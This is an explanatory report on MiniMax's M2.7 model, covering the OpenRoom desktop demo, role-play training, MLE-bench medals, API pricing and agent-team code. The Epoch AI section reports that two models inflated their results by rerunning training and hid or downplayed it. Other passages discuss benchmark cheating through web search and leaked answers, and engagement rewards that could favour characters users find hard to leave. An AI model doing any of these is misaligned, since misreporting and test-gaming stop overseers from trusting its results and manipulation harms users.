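Cursor didn't test a single agent working alone, so its experiment shows the value of good coordination rather than of teams as such. It does suggest that teams have a practical advantage in being able to use an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the rest. Teams that did this produced work of similar quality to teams that used one model throughout, but the costs differed greatly. Lin suspects that the team's strength comes less from working in parallel than from keeping each agent's context small, since a planner never has to read the details of the code. If so, the number of agents is a poor guide to what a team can do. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, for building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, while total tokens kept growing.

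## How OpenRoom works

OpenRoom, which MiniMax presented as an entertainment demo, needs only one agent. A visitor sees a desktop inside a browser, with icons to double-click and windows to drag. A chat panel opens from the bottom-right corner, and the character in it can talk and operate the desktop apps. MiniMax's *VibeApps*, the introduction to the published code, lists nine apps: a music player, chess, Gomoku (five in a row), the card game FreeCell, email, a diary, a photo album, a news reader and a social feed called Twitter.

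People had begun to treat personal agents, including the popular OpenClaw, like friends, and MiniMax took this as a sign that agents could entertain people as well as work for them. A character in OpenRoom can do things that a character in an ordinary chat can only describe, such as putting on music while the user complains about a bad day, or losing at chess and sulking.

DefeatMonkey, who claims to have made OpenRoom, explained in *Show* that users create a character, give it a personality and set up a "mod", a scenario or world for the conversation. They can also import characters from SillyTavern, a program for role-play with language models.

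### A request for jazz

MiniMax's first example of a command is "Play some jazz". The steps that follow the command are easiest to see in a tidier version of the chat code that an outside contributor, SweetSophia, proposed in *refactor* (2026).

The chat panel first loads the actions that each app offers and any memories from earlier conversations, and builds the model's instructions. It then sends all this to the model with the user's message.

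The model replies with a request for a tool. It might start by reading the music player's data to see which tracks are jazz. Once it has found one, it requests an action, which could look like this (the names are invented):

```
app:     MusicApp
action:  PLAY_TRACK
track:   7
```

The panel passes the request to the music player over an event bus, a piece of software that lets parts of a program send each other messages. The player works out its new state from its old state and the action:

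new state = reducer(old state, action)

The reducer is an ordinary function in the app's code. In this case, it changes the state from "no track, paused" to "track 7, playing". The player then redraws whatever depends on the state, such as the track title and the pause button, and the music starts.

The result goes back to the model, which uses another tool to answer the user, perhaps with a remark about the saxophone. The panel can also change the character's picture to match an emotion. In SweetSophia's version, the loop ends when the model does nothing in a round except answer the user. If it also requests another action, it gets another round to handle the result.

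The model therefore never clicks on anything or looks at the screen. M2.7 reads only text, so it couldn't use a screenshot anyway. Actions should be more reliable than clicks, because an app can reject invalid ones. The chess app enforces the rules, for example, so a character shouldn't be able to make an illegal move even if it loses track of the pieces. But the character can operate only apps that have OpenRoom's action system, so it can't use the user's real inbox or music subscription.

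Apps can also send messages to the chat panel. When the user moves a chess piece, the app can report the move, and the panel calls the model again so that the character can respond without the user typing anything. SweetSophia found that the panel briefly stopped listening for these reports each time it redrew itself, so a move reported at that moment would never reach the character.

### The open-source version and the hosted one

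MiniMax also runs OpenRoom on its own website, which connects apps differently from the open-source version. On the website, each app runs in a separate frame, a web page inside the main page. A manager in the main page exchanges messages with a small client program in each frame, according to *@gui/vibe-container*, the notes on the code that handles this. The open-source version replaces the manager with a simple stand-in that contains the event bus.

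Separate frames probably make the website more stable. In the open-source version, one app crashing could crash the whole desktop, and SweetSophia proposed barriers to prevent this.

The versions also store data in different places. The open-source version uses IndexedDB, a database built into web browsers, and MiniMax advertises that the user's data stays there. The same introduction lists cloud storage for the hosted version, so the promise applies only to people who run the code themselves. Even then, the model usually runs on another company's computers, so if the user asks the character what last week's diary entries have in common, the chat panel has to send the entries to that company.

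Anyone who runs the code also needs an API key, a password that lets a program use a company's model at the user's expense. The key can come from a company other than MiniMax. SweetSophia's second proposal, *fix(security): server-side API key management and SSRF hardening* (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the permitted providers and includes a setting for models on the user's own computer. So the user equips OpenRoom with a model, which may not be M2.7, whereas CnTechPost described the model as equipped with OpenRoom.

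This second proposal also dealt with a security problem. OpenRoom kept the keys in the browser's storage, where a malicious script on the page could read them and run up charges. SweetSophia moved them to a file outside the browser and limited the addresses OpenRoom could forward requests to.

### Making a new app

DefeatMonkey wrote that anyone can build a new app by describing it. That is roughly true, but the user can't do it by asking the character. The work happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal outside the OpenRoom desktop. The user types a command with a name and a description, such as a weather app with five-day forecasts and temperature charts, and Claude Code goes through six stages:

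1. Requirement analysis settles what the app should do.
2. Architecture design sets out its components, its data and the form of its state.
3. Task planning breaks the work into manageable pieces.
4. Code generation produces the program.
5. Asset generation produces icons and images.
6. Project integration registers the app, so that it appears on the desktop.

Suppose the organizer of the classmates' dinner wants a guest-list app. In the first stage, Claude Code might decide that the app has to record names, diets and replies. In the second, it would define the state as a list of guests, each with a diet and a yes-or-no reply. By the end of the fourth, the app needs a window for the user and a set of actions for the character, such as adding a guest. Without those actions, the user could still click through the list, but the character couldn't use it. Once the app is on the desktop, the user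 can write, "Jonas is coming and he's vegetarian," and the character can update the list.

Every app has the same folder structure, which includes its actions, its starting data and a guide in English and Chinese. This probably helps Claude Code as much as it helps human programmers, since Claude Code can copy the pattern of an existing app.

Changing an app takes four stages: impact analysis, planning, implementation and verification. The six stages for a new app don't include verification, though Claude Code may well test the program as it writes it. The user can stop and resume, or go back to a particular stage. If the guest list has the right design but bad code, the user can restart from code generation and keep the work from the first three stages.

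One agent can do all six stages in order. A reader could easily connect the stages with the agent team that MiniMax's video showed building a product prototype, because they sound like departments of a small software company. However, MiniMax mentions no agents with separate roles in its introduction, and its files for the workflow contain a command, definitions of the stages and rules for the code. Claude Code also normally runs on Anthropic's models, so even if it started a team for this work, the result would not be evidence about M2.7.

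### Training a model to stay in character

OpenRoom's apps are of little use if the character doesn't stay consistent. MiniMax had been working on this problem for three years in Talkie and Xingye, its apps for chatting with fictional characters. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes role-play as a separate part of the training data, with its own test and reward. MiniMax gives a longer account in a post about M2-her, a model it built for role-play. The two descriptions match closely, so M2.7 probably had similar training to M2-her, though perhaps less of it.

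The main difficulty is that role-play has no single correct answer. MiniMax's example is a character who hides affection behind rudeness. If the user asks, "Do you like me?", the character could blush and deny it or coldly call the user annoying, and both would fit. Wrong replies are much easier to identify, such as one in which the character forgets that the user is her brother. MiniMax therefore built Role-Play Bench to test for mistakes.

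In the test, one model plays the character and another plays the user for 100 turns, three times per scenario. A judge model then reads each conversation in pieces of 20 turns. The public part of the test, MiniMax's *role play bench* (2026), has 50 scenarios in Chinese and 45 in English, and it combines three scores:

overall = 0.5 × Worlds + 0.25 × Stories + 0.25 × Preferences

The Worlds score falls when a model mixes languages, confuses characters or breaks the rules of the setting. The Stories score falls when the plot stalls, the phrasing repeats or the character changes without a reason. A model loses points for Preferences if it ignores the user, refuses too much or speaks for the user, for example by writing "You take my hand" when the user has not done so.

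M2-her came first among eleven models with a score of 84.65. Doubao-1.5-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and GPT-5.1 both scored about 80.6. M2-her was only fifth on Stories, but it would still lead without the heavy weight for Worlds. With equal weights, it would score 86.0, and Doubao would still be second with 83.2.

However, MiniMax had an advantage because it designed the test and trained M2-her on conversations that it produced in much the same way as the test conversations. M2.7 is not among the eleven models, so these results don't show how well it stays in character.

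To produce the training conversations, MiniMax had models with different writing styles play the character and the user, while a planning program steered the plot and mood. The system wrote several versions of a reply and kept the best. Periodically, a judge model reviewed the latest part of the conversation and rewrote anything that had gone wrong, and the conversation continued from the corrected text. These corrections matter in a long story because later turns may build on a mistake, such as a sailor clapping his hands in turn 12 after losing an arm in turn 5.

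MiniMax also used many kinds of scenario in the conversations, because a model trained mostly on common plots makes its characters too alike. Even obscure characters on MiniMax's apps had loyal users, who came for the quirks that such a model would lose.

The last part of the training used feedback from users of MiniMax's apps, including how long they stayed and when they regenerated a reply. These signals are hard to interpret. For example, users regenerated replies mostly at turning points, such as a confession of love, where they wanted the perfect line and may have had no complaint about the first one. MiniMax tried to correct for the habits of different groups of users and discarded low-quality feedback. It found that session length predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns. Training on this feedback made replies less varied, often by the second pass through the data, so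 MiniMax stopped early when variety fell.

Rewarding session length is slightly worrying because people stay longer with characters they enjoy, but also with characters that make it hard to leave. A model could learn to play either kind.

### One character at a time

The chat code runs one agent in a single loop. It identifies each session by one active character and one active mod, and saves a separate history for each combination. A user can create many characters, but they don't talk to each other. The event bus that MiniMax's notes describe as "for Agent communication" connects the agent with the apps, which are ordinary programs rather than agents.

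OpenRoom has an option called "Add my Agent", whose name suggests that users can add their own agent, but the introduction to the code doesn't mention it. Even if users can do this, a second agent on the desktop would make a team only if the two agents had different roles and worked on the same task.

In its post on M2-her, MiniMax named "Multi-character Coordination" as a future aim, in which several agents would share a world, develop a story together and keep their own personalities. This would need at least two of the abilities that MiniMax listed for Agent Teams, role boundaries and behavioural differentiation. OpenRoom would be a natural place to try it.

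The role-play training may be more relevant to teams than the demo is. It penalizes the model for speaking for the user, which teaches it not to take over its partner's part. A similar failure occurred in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, when the customer's agent began to act for the hotel. M2.7 might therefore keep to a role in a team somewhat better than a model without such training. But a critic in a team also has to find faults, and a model that stayed in character as a critic for 100 turns would get full marks on Role-Play Bench even if it never found one.

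### Reception and present state

By early September 2026, about 1,300 people had starred the OpenRoom repository on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it, but only nine were following its changes. DefeatMonkey's post had no comments.

The repository had 41 commits by then. Another user's copy had nine and almost the same introduction, so work on the original probably continued for a while after its release.

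However, MiniMax has been slow to accept SweetSophia's two proposals, both submitted on 3 April. The one about stolen keys was still open on 20 June, eleven weeks later, and the one to tidy the chat code was still open on 6 July. The only reviews on either came from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant.

OpenRoom also doesn't seem to have become a product. In late September, the menu on MiniMax's website listed Talkie, MiniMax Code and tools for design and audio, but not OpenRoom, and OpenRoom isn't in the menu on the December page about M4 either. MiniMax has probably stopped giving it much attention. The licence lets anyone continue developing the code. SweetSophia combined the two proposals in a separate copy and kept fixing things there, including a chess board that crashed in browsers without 3D graphics.

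## The machine-learning competition test

MiniMax also used a single agent for its 22 machine-learning competitions. The agent spent 24 hours on each one, kept notes, criticised its own results and won a medal about two-thirds of the time. The medals are good evidence that M2.7 could do routine machine-learning work for a day without help, but they don't show that the notes and self-criticism helped.

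### How MLE-bench awards medals

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions. Each sets a prediction problem, such as estimating taxi fares, and ranks the teams by how well their models predict. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into a test for agents.

For each competition, the agent receives a description, training data with the right answers, and test data without them. It has to write code that trains a model, run the model on the test data and submit the predictions. A grading program scores them and works out where they would have placed among the human entries.

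Medals follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, an entry has to place 13th or better for gold and 150th or better for bronze. With 80 teams, 32nd place is enough for bronze. The medal rate is the share of attempts that earn any medal, so a bronze counts as much as a gold.

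MLE Bench Lite consists of the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated lowest in complexity. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each in under two hours, excluding training time. The tasks include recognising dog breeds in photos, finding whale calls in recordings and spotting insults in comments. A sensible solution may still fall well short of a medal, because medals depend on how it ranks against other entrants' solutions.

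The comparison with people is uneven. Human teams often had weeks or months, while an agent normally gets 24 hours. But an agent can use methods developed since the competition took place. One of the Lite competitions, on identifying birds by their song, dates from 2013.

Agents do much worse on the other 53 competitions. The leaderboard on *mle bench*, OpenAI's page for the test's code, lists a system called MLEvolve, running Gemini 3 Pro, with a medal rate of 80.3% on Lite, 57.9% on the medium competitions and 42.2% on the hardest. MiniMax published a score only for Lite.

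### One agent for 24 hours

MiniMax's agent had a command line, web search and one NVIDIA A30, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). MiniMax wrote that the harness had three parts, which it called short-term memory, self-feedback and self-optimization.

An attempt at the taxi competition might have gone like this (the details are invented). The agent can't see the test answers, so it sets aside some of the training data as a validation set to check its models. In the first round, it trains a model that predicts the fare from the distance, and the typical error on the validation set is $4. It records what it tried and how well it worked in a memory file.

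The agent then criticises its result. The largest errors are on trips to the airport, where taxis charge a flat fare, and the model cannot recognise those trips. In the second round, the agent reads the file and adds the distance to the airport as an input, and the error falls to $3.40. In the third, it trains a much larger model, which takes five hours to train and does worse. It records that too, so that it won't try the same idea again.

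After 24 hours, MiniMax takes the version that did best on the validation set and scores it on the test data. This is sound because the test score should reveal whether the agent has found a model that just happens to suit its validation set.

A single agent does the work, writes the notes and criticises the result, so the medals are not evidence about Agent Teams. MiniMax later said that one reason to use a team is that a single agent has to judge its own work. That matters less here because the agent can use the validation score to correct its judgement.

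M2.7 also has the same parameters at the end of the 24 hours as at the beginning. Only its competition entry improves. MiniMax doesn't say that lessons from one competition carried over to the next. "Self-evolution" is therefore close to a machine-learning engineer's ordinary work of trying things, taking notes and trying again.

### The scores

The best of the three runs earned 9 gold medals, 5 silver and 1 bronze, and the average medal rate was 66.6%. If the rate counts all 22 competitions in each run, the three runs earned 44 medals in 66 attempts, or 66.67%, which MiniMax seems to have cut to one decimal place instead of rounding. The other two runs would then have earned 29 medals between them. Neither can have had more than the best run's 15, so one must have earned 15 and the other 14.

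The same calculation works for the other models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The medal counts below are derived from the published rates.

| Model | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |

OpenAI asks developers to report the standard error, a measure of how much an average would vary if they repeated the test. MiniMax doesn't report it, but runs of 15, 15 and 14 medals give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This figure includes only chance variation between runs. Using a different set of 22 competitions could change the scores by more, since each competition is worth 4.5 percentage points in a run.

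M2.7 won one fewer medal per run than GPT-5.4, a difference too small to mean much. Its lead over M2.5, more than three medals per run, is more convincing. The original M2 scored about 40%, so the series gained 26.6 points in under five months. MiniMax writes that all models shared the same harness on agent tests, so the harness alone is unlikely to explain these gains. MiniMax attributes them to new kinds of task in the training data, including autonomous machine-learning engineering.

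If the other companies' models also ran in this harness, they too took notes and criticised their own results. Three of them, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, won more medals than M2.7. So if the test measures a capacity for self-evolution, M2.7 has less of it than those three, though MiniMax presented this capacity as a special feature of M2.7.

In March, MiniMax said M2.7 scored behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and The Decoder repeated the ranking. The May technical report also puts Sonnet 4.6 ahead, leaving M2.7 tied for fourth with Gemini 3.1 Pro. MiniMax may not have had Sonnet's score in March, but its launch chart included both Sonnet and MLE Bench Lite, according to The Decoder, so the omission is a little hard to explain.

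### Old competitions and web search

Kaggle competitors often publish their code, and winners explain their methods in discussion posts. An agent that reads these may win a medal without doing much engineering. The rules of MLE-bench therefore forbid agents from looking at solutions online. They also require a separate model to produce the predictions, so that an agent can't write down answers it remembers.

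Chan and colleagues provide two tools for catching violations. One uses a language model to search the agent's logs for forbidden behaviour. The other compares the agent's code with 50 of the top public notebooks for the competition, and more than 60% similarity disqualifies the attempt.

Internet access does not in itself break the rules, but developers should disclose it. MiniMax disclosed it in its technical report, but its March description of the competitions didn't mention web search. Neither document says whether MiniMax blocked Kaggle and GitHub, which host many of the solutions, or whether it used the two tools.

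An agent could cheat without intending to. If it searched for ways to detect whale calls in noisy recordings, a reasonable thing to look up, one of the first results could easily be the winner's explanation. The similarity check would catch copied code, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to detect an agent borrowing only the general strategy.

M2.7's training data may also have included some of the solutions. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of data from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing the first few. They then looked for signs that such memorization raises scores. GPT-4o did no better on competitions it was more familiar with. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions to disguise the competitions, its medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals.

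This is somewhat reassuring about memorisation. But GPT-4o won so few medals that it may not have been able to use what it remembered, and Chan and colleagues gave no guarantees about later models. The experiments also don't address web search, which lets an agent find a solution it never memorised.

Some of the competitions have faults. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on the website Reddit succeeded, and the data include a field that reveals the answer. OpenAI says the test should drop this competition. MiniMax doesn't list the competitions in which M2.7 won medals, but dropping this one can't change its medal rate much. The rate would be 65.1% if the agent had won a medal in this competition in all three runs, and 69.8% if it had won none.

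In three other Lite competitions, the best and median entries have almost the same score, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether an entry earns a medal.

Despite these problems, the comparison between M2.7 and M2.5 is fairly good if every model had web search and faced the same faulty competitions. The comparison with people is much less reliable, because the people who entered the bird competition in 2013 couldn't read the winning solution first.

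### M2.7 against the leaderboard

A system called Disarray, which combined four models, had the highest Lite score, 90.9%, among 26 entries in a version of the leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 14 February 2026. OpenAI marked that entry and one other because their developers disclosed that the agents used leaked test answers, and later moved both to a separate list. The highest score without that mark was 80.3%, which MLEvolve and another system, PiEvolve, both reached with Gemini 3 Pro.

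The newest of these entries is about a month older than M2.7. M2.7's 66.6% would have tied for 11th place among them with a system that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, for only 12 hours. M2.7 would have ranked lower on the full leaderboard at its launch, because several higher-scoring entries had been added by then. Other entrants used different software and hardware, so this is a weak comparison between models, but it shows that 66.6% was a good score in early 2026, though well short of the best.

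Some entrants used several agents. In May, Orze (2026) reported medals in 20 of the 22 Lite competitions, using an open-source framework that gives agents different roles, with Claude Opus 4 and a Moonshot model. That was a single run with different models and a faster chip, so it doesn't show that the roles helped.

### Whether the notes and self-criticism helped

MiniMax's technical report charts M2.7's medal rate rising over the 24 hours and describes this as "clear cumulative improvement". But the rate would probably rise even if the agent learned nothing from one round to the next.

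Suppose an agent forgets everything after each round and has a 10% chance in each round of producing an entry good enough for a medal. After ten rounds, the chance that it has produced at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the validation scores are accurate enough to pick out that entry, the medal rate rises from 10% to 65% without memory or self-criticism.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with real agents. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight separate attempts. (The second figure counts a competition if any of the eight earned a medal, so it assumes that someone can always pick the best entry.)

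The harness may also help just by keeping the agent working. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three harnesses on all 75 competitions. It won medals in 8.7% of them with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. In those two, the agent often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although it was instructed to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting it to improve its score. MiniMax's loop presumably does the same, and much of the loop's benefit might come from the instruction to try again.

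How an agent revises its solutions also affects its score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* treats the task as a search through possible solutions, with rules for which solution to revise next and what kinds of change to make. A better combination of these rules raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. On OpenAI's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores from 62.1% to 75.8% on Lite depending on the software around it, a range nearly as wide as the gap between M2.5 and M2.7.

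*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that one model can perform very differently in different harnesses. It concludes that gains from one harness don't reliably carry over to others, and proposes reinforcement learning on machine-learning tasks instead. M2.7 improved on M2.5 in a shared harness, which fits that view quite well.

MiniMax could measure the effect of its loop by running M2.7 for 24 hours without the self-criticism, then without the memory file, then with a fresh start in every round. It reports none of these runs. The memory file seems likely to help on long attempts, if only because it stops the agent from repeating failures. The effect of the self-criticism is harder to predict, since a model that doesn't understand why its predictions are poor may write a confident but wrong explanation and follow it for hours.

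MiniMax has also given two accounts of who made the harness. In March, it wrote, "We designed and implemented a simple harness". According to the technical report, the harness contained no human-written code. Both can be true if employees chose the design and had a model write the program. In that case, people still decided that the agent should keep notes and criticise itself, the features that MiniMax presents as self-evolution.

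### A hundred rounds on a harness

In the 100-round experiment, M2.7 worked on one of MiniMax's internal harnesses, not a competition entry, to help a model program better in it. In each round, it analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the harness, reran the tests, and then kept or undid the change. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

M2.7 searched for better values of three settings that control how the model picks its words. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and the other two discourage repetition. M2.7 also wrote more specific instructions for the work and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. These are familiar adjustments that an engineer might eventually make, but having an agent make them overnight would be useful. This work is closer to self-improvement than the competitions are, because it produces a better harness for later work.

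However, MiniMax doesn't say whether the 30% gain is relative or in percentage points. If the model solved 40% of the tasks at first, a relative gain would bring it to 52%, and a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 70%. MiniMax also doesn't say whether it measured the gain on tasks that M2.7 had not used to choose its changes.

Choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. If a test had 200 tasks, the model had an even chance on each, and all 100 changes were useless, scores would still vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of the 100 would score about 59%, which looks like an 18% improvement on 50%. Scores on real tasks vary less, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a 30% gain, but it could explain part of it. The competitions avoid this problem by using separate test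 data.

### The claim about research work

The agent that helps MiniMax's reinforcement learning team looks up earlier work, prepares the data, runs experiments, investigates odd results and fixes code. People plan the experiments and make the major decisions, and the agent can continue a limited analysis by itself between reviews.

In March, MiniMax wrote that M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow". The technical report says that the model absorbs 30% to 50% of the team's daily workload. This is a stronger claim, because a model may be capable of work that people still do themselves. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured the share, which could be of steps, tasks or hours.

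If the figure refers to hours of human work, and checking the agent takes no time, the same people could run 1.4 to 2 times as many experiments. The real gain is probably smaller, because somebody has to check the agent's work and an experiment that needs three days of computing still takes three days. If MiniMax counted steps instead of hours, the gain could be much smaller still, because reading a log may take a minute and deciding what to try next may take a week.

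### Inventing a training method

The competitions, the harness experiment and the daily research work consist mainly of applying known methods to problems people have already defined. A model that could drive its own development would also need to find new methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this ability in two models newer than M2.7.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, 125 times what M2.7 had for one competition, and neither could use the internet. Epoch AI compared their results with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention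 that was not in their training data. SDPO changes a model's parameters by training it to learn from its own mistakes, whereas M2.7's parameters did not change during the competitions.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, though, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI corrected for this and excluded gains that didn't count. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

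Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both agents recognised that selecting results this way was misleading. The same kind of selection could have inflated M2.7's 30% gain, though there is no sign that M2.7 did it deliberately. People have to check the results of an agent that runs 100 rounds alone, which takes up some of the time it saves.

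Knowing about SDPO wasn't enough for agents to match the original either. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Implementing a research idea can therefore be as hard for current agents as coming up with one.

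Matching SDPO is a demanding standard because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most people with the same budget and no hint would probably fail too. SDPO is also only one invention. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Still, the competitions were very different from Epoch AI's task. M2.7 could earn a medal by carefully applying well-known techniques to an old problem, possibly one with published solutions that could be found online. Epoch AI's agents also had a clear score to improve, and far more computing time, but the method they had to beat already used the well-known techniques.

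## Using M2.7 through MiniMax Agent, the API and open weights

At launch, people could use M2.7 through MiniMax Agent, the company's chatbot that carries out tasks, or through the API, which lets a program send requests to the model. MiniMax supplied the harness for MiniMax Agent, while developers using the API supplied their own. Developers could build a team through the API from the first day, but MiniMax Agent didn't get Agent Teams until the update in May.

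### MiniMax Agent before the May update

In March, MiniMax described the team in its video as one "we use internally" and didn't offer it to customers. In its post about the update, MiniMax listed Agent Teams as a new feature and wrote that users of the desktop app could "now" run several agents in parallel and create agents with different roles, which implies they couldn't before.

However, some earlier MiniMax products used several agents. According to a report on longform.social, MaxClaw, an agent that people could message through Telegram, came with more than 10,000 ready-made "Experts" in February, including multi-agent research teams. So some customers could probably start a ready-made team in March, perhaps one that ran on M2.7. There is no sign that they could define their own roles or use the team from the video.

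### API prices and limits

The API offered two versions of the model, which MiniMax says give identical results at different speeds. The prices below are per million tokens and come from MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, a later price list. The speeds come from *Technical specifications of MiniMax-M2.7 API*, a summary of MiniMax's documentation by the reseller CometAPI.

| | M2.7 | M2.7-highspeed |
|---|---|---|
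| Input | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Output | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Reading stored input | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Storing input | $0.375 | $0.375 |
| Tokens per second | about 60 | about 100 |

VentureBeat reported the same prices, $0.30 and $1.20, at launch. MiniMax charges a fifth of the normal price for stored input, which is text the API processed in an earlier call.

Both versions have a context limit of 204,800 tokens, or about 154,000 English words by MiniMax's rule of thumb. The limit applies to each agent separately, so four agents could hold four times as much between them, but no single agent could read it all at once.

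Developers could also pay by subscription. The standard plans cost $10, $20 or $50 a month for 1,500, 4,500 or 15,000 requests every five hours, and plans with the faster version cost $40 to $150 a month. One request is roughly one call to the model, so an agent that runs for 20 rounds uses about 20 requests. MiniMax published instructions for connecting M2.7 to more than 11 tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode.

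### Building a team through the API

To build a team, a developer needs a separate conversation and role prompt for each agent, a folder of shared files, and a program that decides which agent runs next.

KDnuggets published working code for the basic part of an agent team, a loop in which one agent calls the model and runs the tools the model requests. The code uses Anthropic's SDK with the API address changed to MiniMax's. It was written for M3, but VentureBeat described the same address change for M2.7.

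The sketch below extends that loop to the classmates' dinner, with a planner added to the searcher, the budget agent and the critic.

```
function run(agent, message):
    add message to history[agent]
    repeat up to 20 times:
        reply = M2.7(role[agent], tools[agent], history[agent])
        add the whole reply to history[agent]
        if reply requests no tool:
            return reply
        run the tools, add the results to history[agent]
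    stop everything and tell the user

run(planner, "Write the host's requirements to brief.txt")
repeat up to 3 times:
    run(searcher, "Read brief.txt and any notes, write proposal.txt")
    cost  = run(budget, "Check the prices, write cost_notes.txt")
    fault = run(critic, "Look for faults, write fault_notes.txt")
    if cost and fault both begin with PASS:
        show proposal.txt to the user and stop
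tell the user that no proposal passed
```

The function at the top is the ordinary one-agent loop. The rest is the controlling program, which contains no AI. It is much simpler than MiniMax's Team Engine because the agents work in a fixed order and can't interrupt each other.

The program can check for the word PASS, though the role prompts would have to explain it. None of the agents has a tool for sending invitations, so the searcher can't send them too early.

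This design would work with almost any model that can use tools, with or without special training for teamwork.

### Why the harness must return the model's reasoning

The line that adds "the whole reply" to the history is easy to get wrong. A reply from M2.7 can contain reasoning as well as text and tool requests, and some harnesses leave out the reasoning when they save it.

Models in the M2 series reason between tool calls as well as at the start of a task. MiniMax (2025) calls this interleaved thinking and explains that the model has to carry its reasoning forward from one step to the next. The model keeps no state between calls, so it loses its earlier reasoning unless the harness sends that reasoning back.

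Suppose the searcher reads the bistro's website, reasons, "Large groups only on Sundays, so the bistro is out. Try the Greek place, but check that it has a table indoors," and then requests the Greek restaurant's page. If the harness saves only the request, the history in the model's next call will show that it opened the page, but not that it planned to check for an indoor table. The bistro's website is still in the history, so the model could work out again why it rejected the bistro, but that takes extra tokens, and it may miss the Sunday restriction the second time.

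MiniMax tested M2, the first model in the series, with and without its earlier reasoning. On Tau², a test of conversations in which the agent uses tools to help a customer, M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, it scored 44.0 with the reasoning and 31.4 without it. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, at 69.4 against 67.2. The effect on M2.7 may differ.

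MiniMax blamed the problem mainly on a widely used OpenAI request format, which had no place for returning reasoning. Anthropic's format had one, but many applications still left the reasoning out. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its own version of the OpenAI format.

In a team, each agent should get back only its own reasoning. If the critic also received the searcher's reasoning, it would have more to read and might adopt the searcher's assumptions, which would make it much less useful as a critic.

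### What a four-agent task costs

The cost depends mostly on how often the agents reread their histories. Suppose each of the four agents starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and makes 20 calls to M2.7. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's history, 500 from the model (including reasoning) and 1,500 from the tools.

An agent's first call then has 5,000 tokens of input, its second 7,000 and its last 43,000. The average is 24,000, so 20 calls add up to 480,000 tokens of input per agent and 1.92 million for the team. Only 43,000 tokens per agent are new, because each call repeats everything in the one before.

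| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored for reuse | 172,000 | $0.375 | $0.0645 |
| Stored input, read again | 1,748,000 | $0.06 | $0.1049 |
| Output | 40,000 | $1.20 | $0.0480 |
| Total | 1,960,000 | | $0.2174 |

The team costs about 22 cents, and nearly half of that pays for rereading. If the API stored nothing, the same work would cost 62 cents. The faster version would cost about 27 cents and cut the time spent writing from 11 minutes to just under 7, if the agents work one after another. (This ignores the time that tools take and any charge for them. MiniMax now charges one cent for each web search on its own servers, so 20 searches would nearly double the bill.)

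VentureBeat reported that API prices hadn't changed since M2.5. That was true of ordinary input and output, but on the later price list, rereading stored input costs twice as much with M2.7 as with M2.5. The same task would cost 16 or 17 cents with M2.5, so M2.7 is roughly 30% more expensive for this kind of work.

A single agent that made all 80 calls in one conversation would cost about 50 cents, more than twice as much as the team, because it would process a much longer history. Its last call would have 163,000 tokens of input, which still fits within the limit. But a single agent doesn't have to brief or message other agents, so it should need fewer calls. With these numbers, it would be cheaper than the team if it finished in 49 calls or fewer.

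### From closed model to downloadable weights

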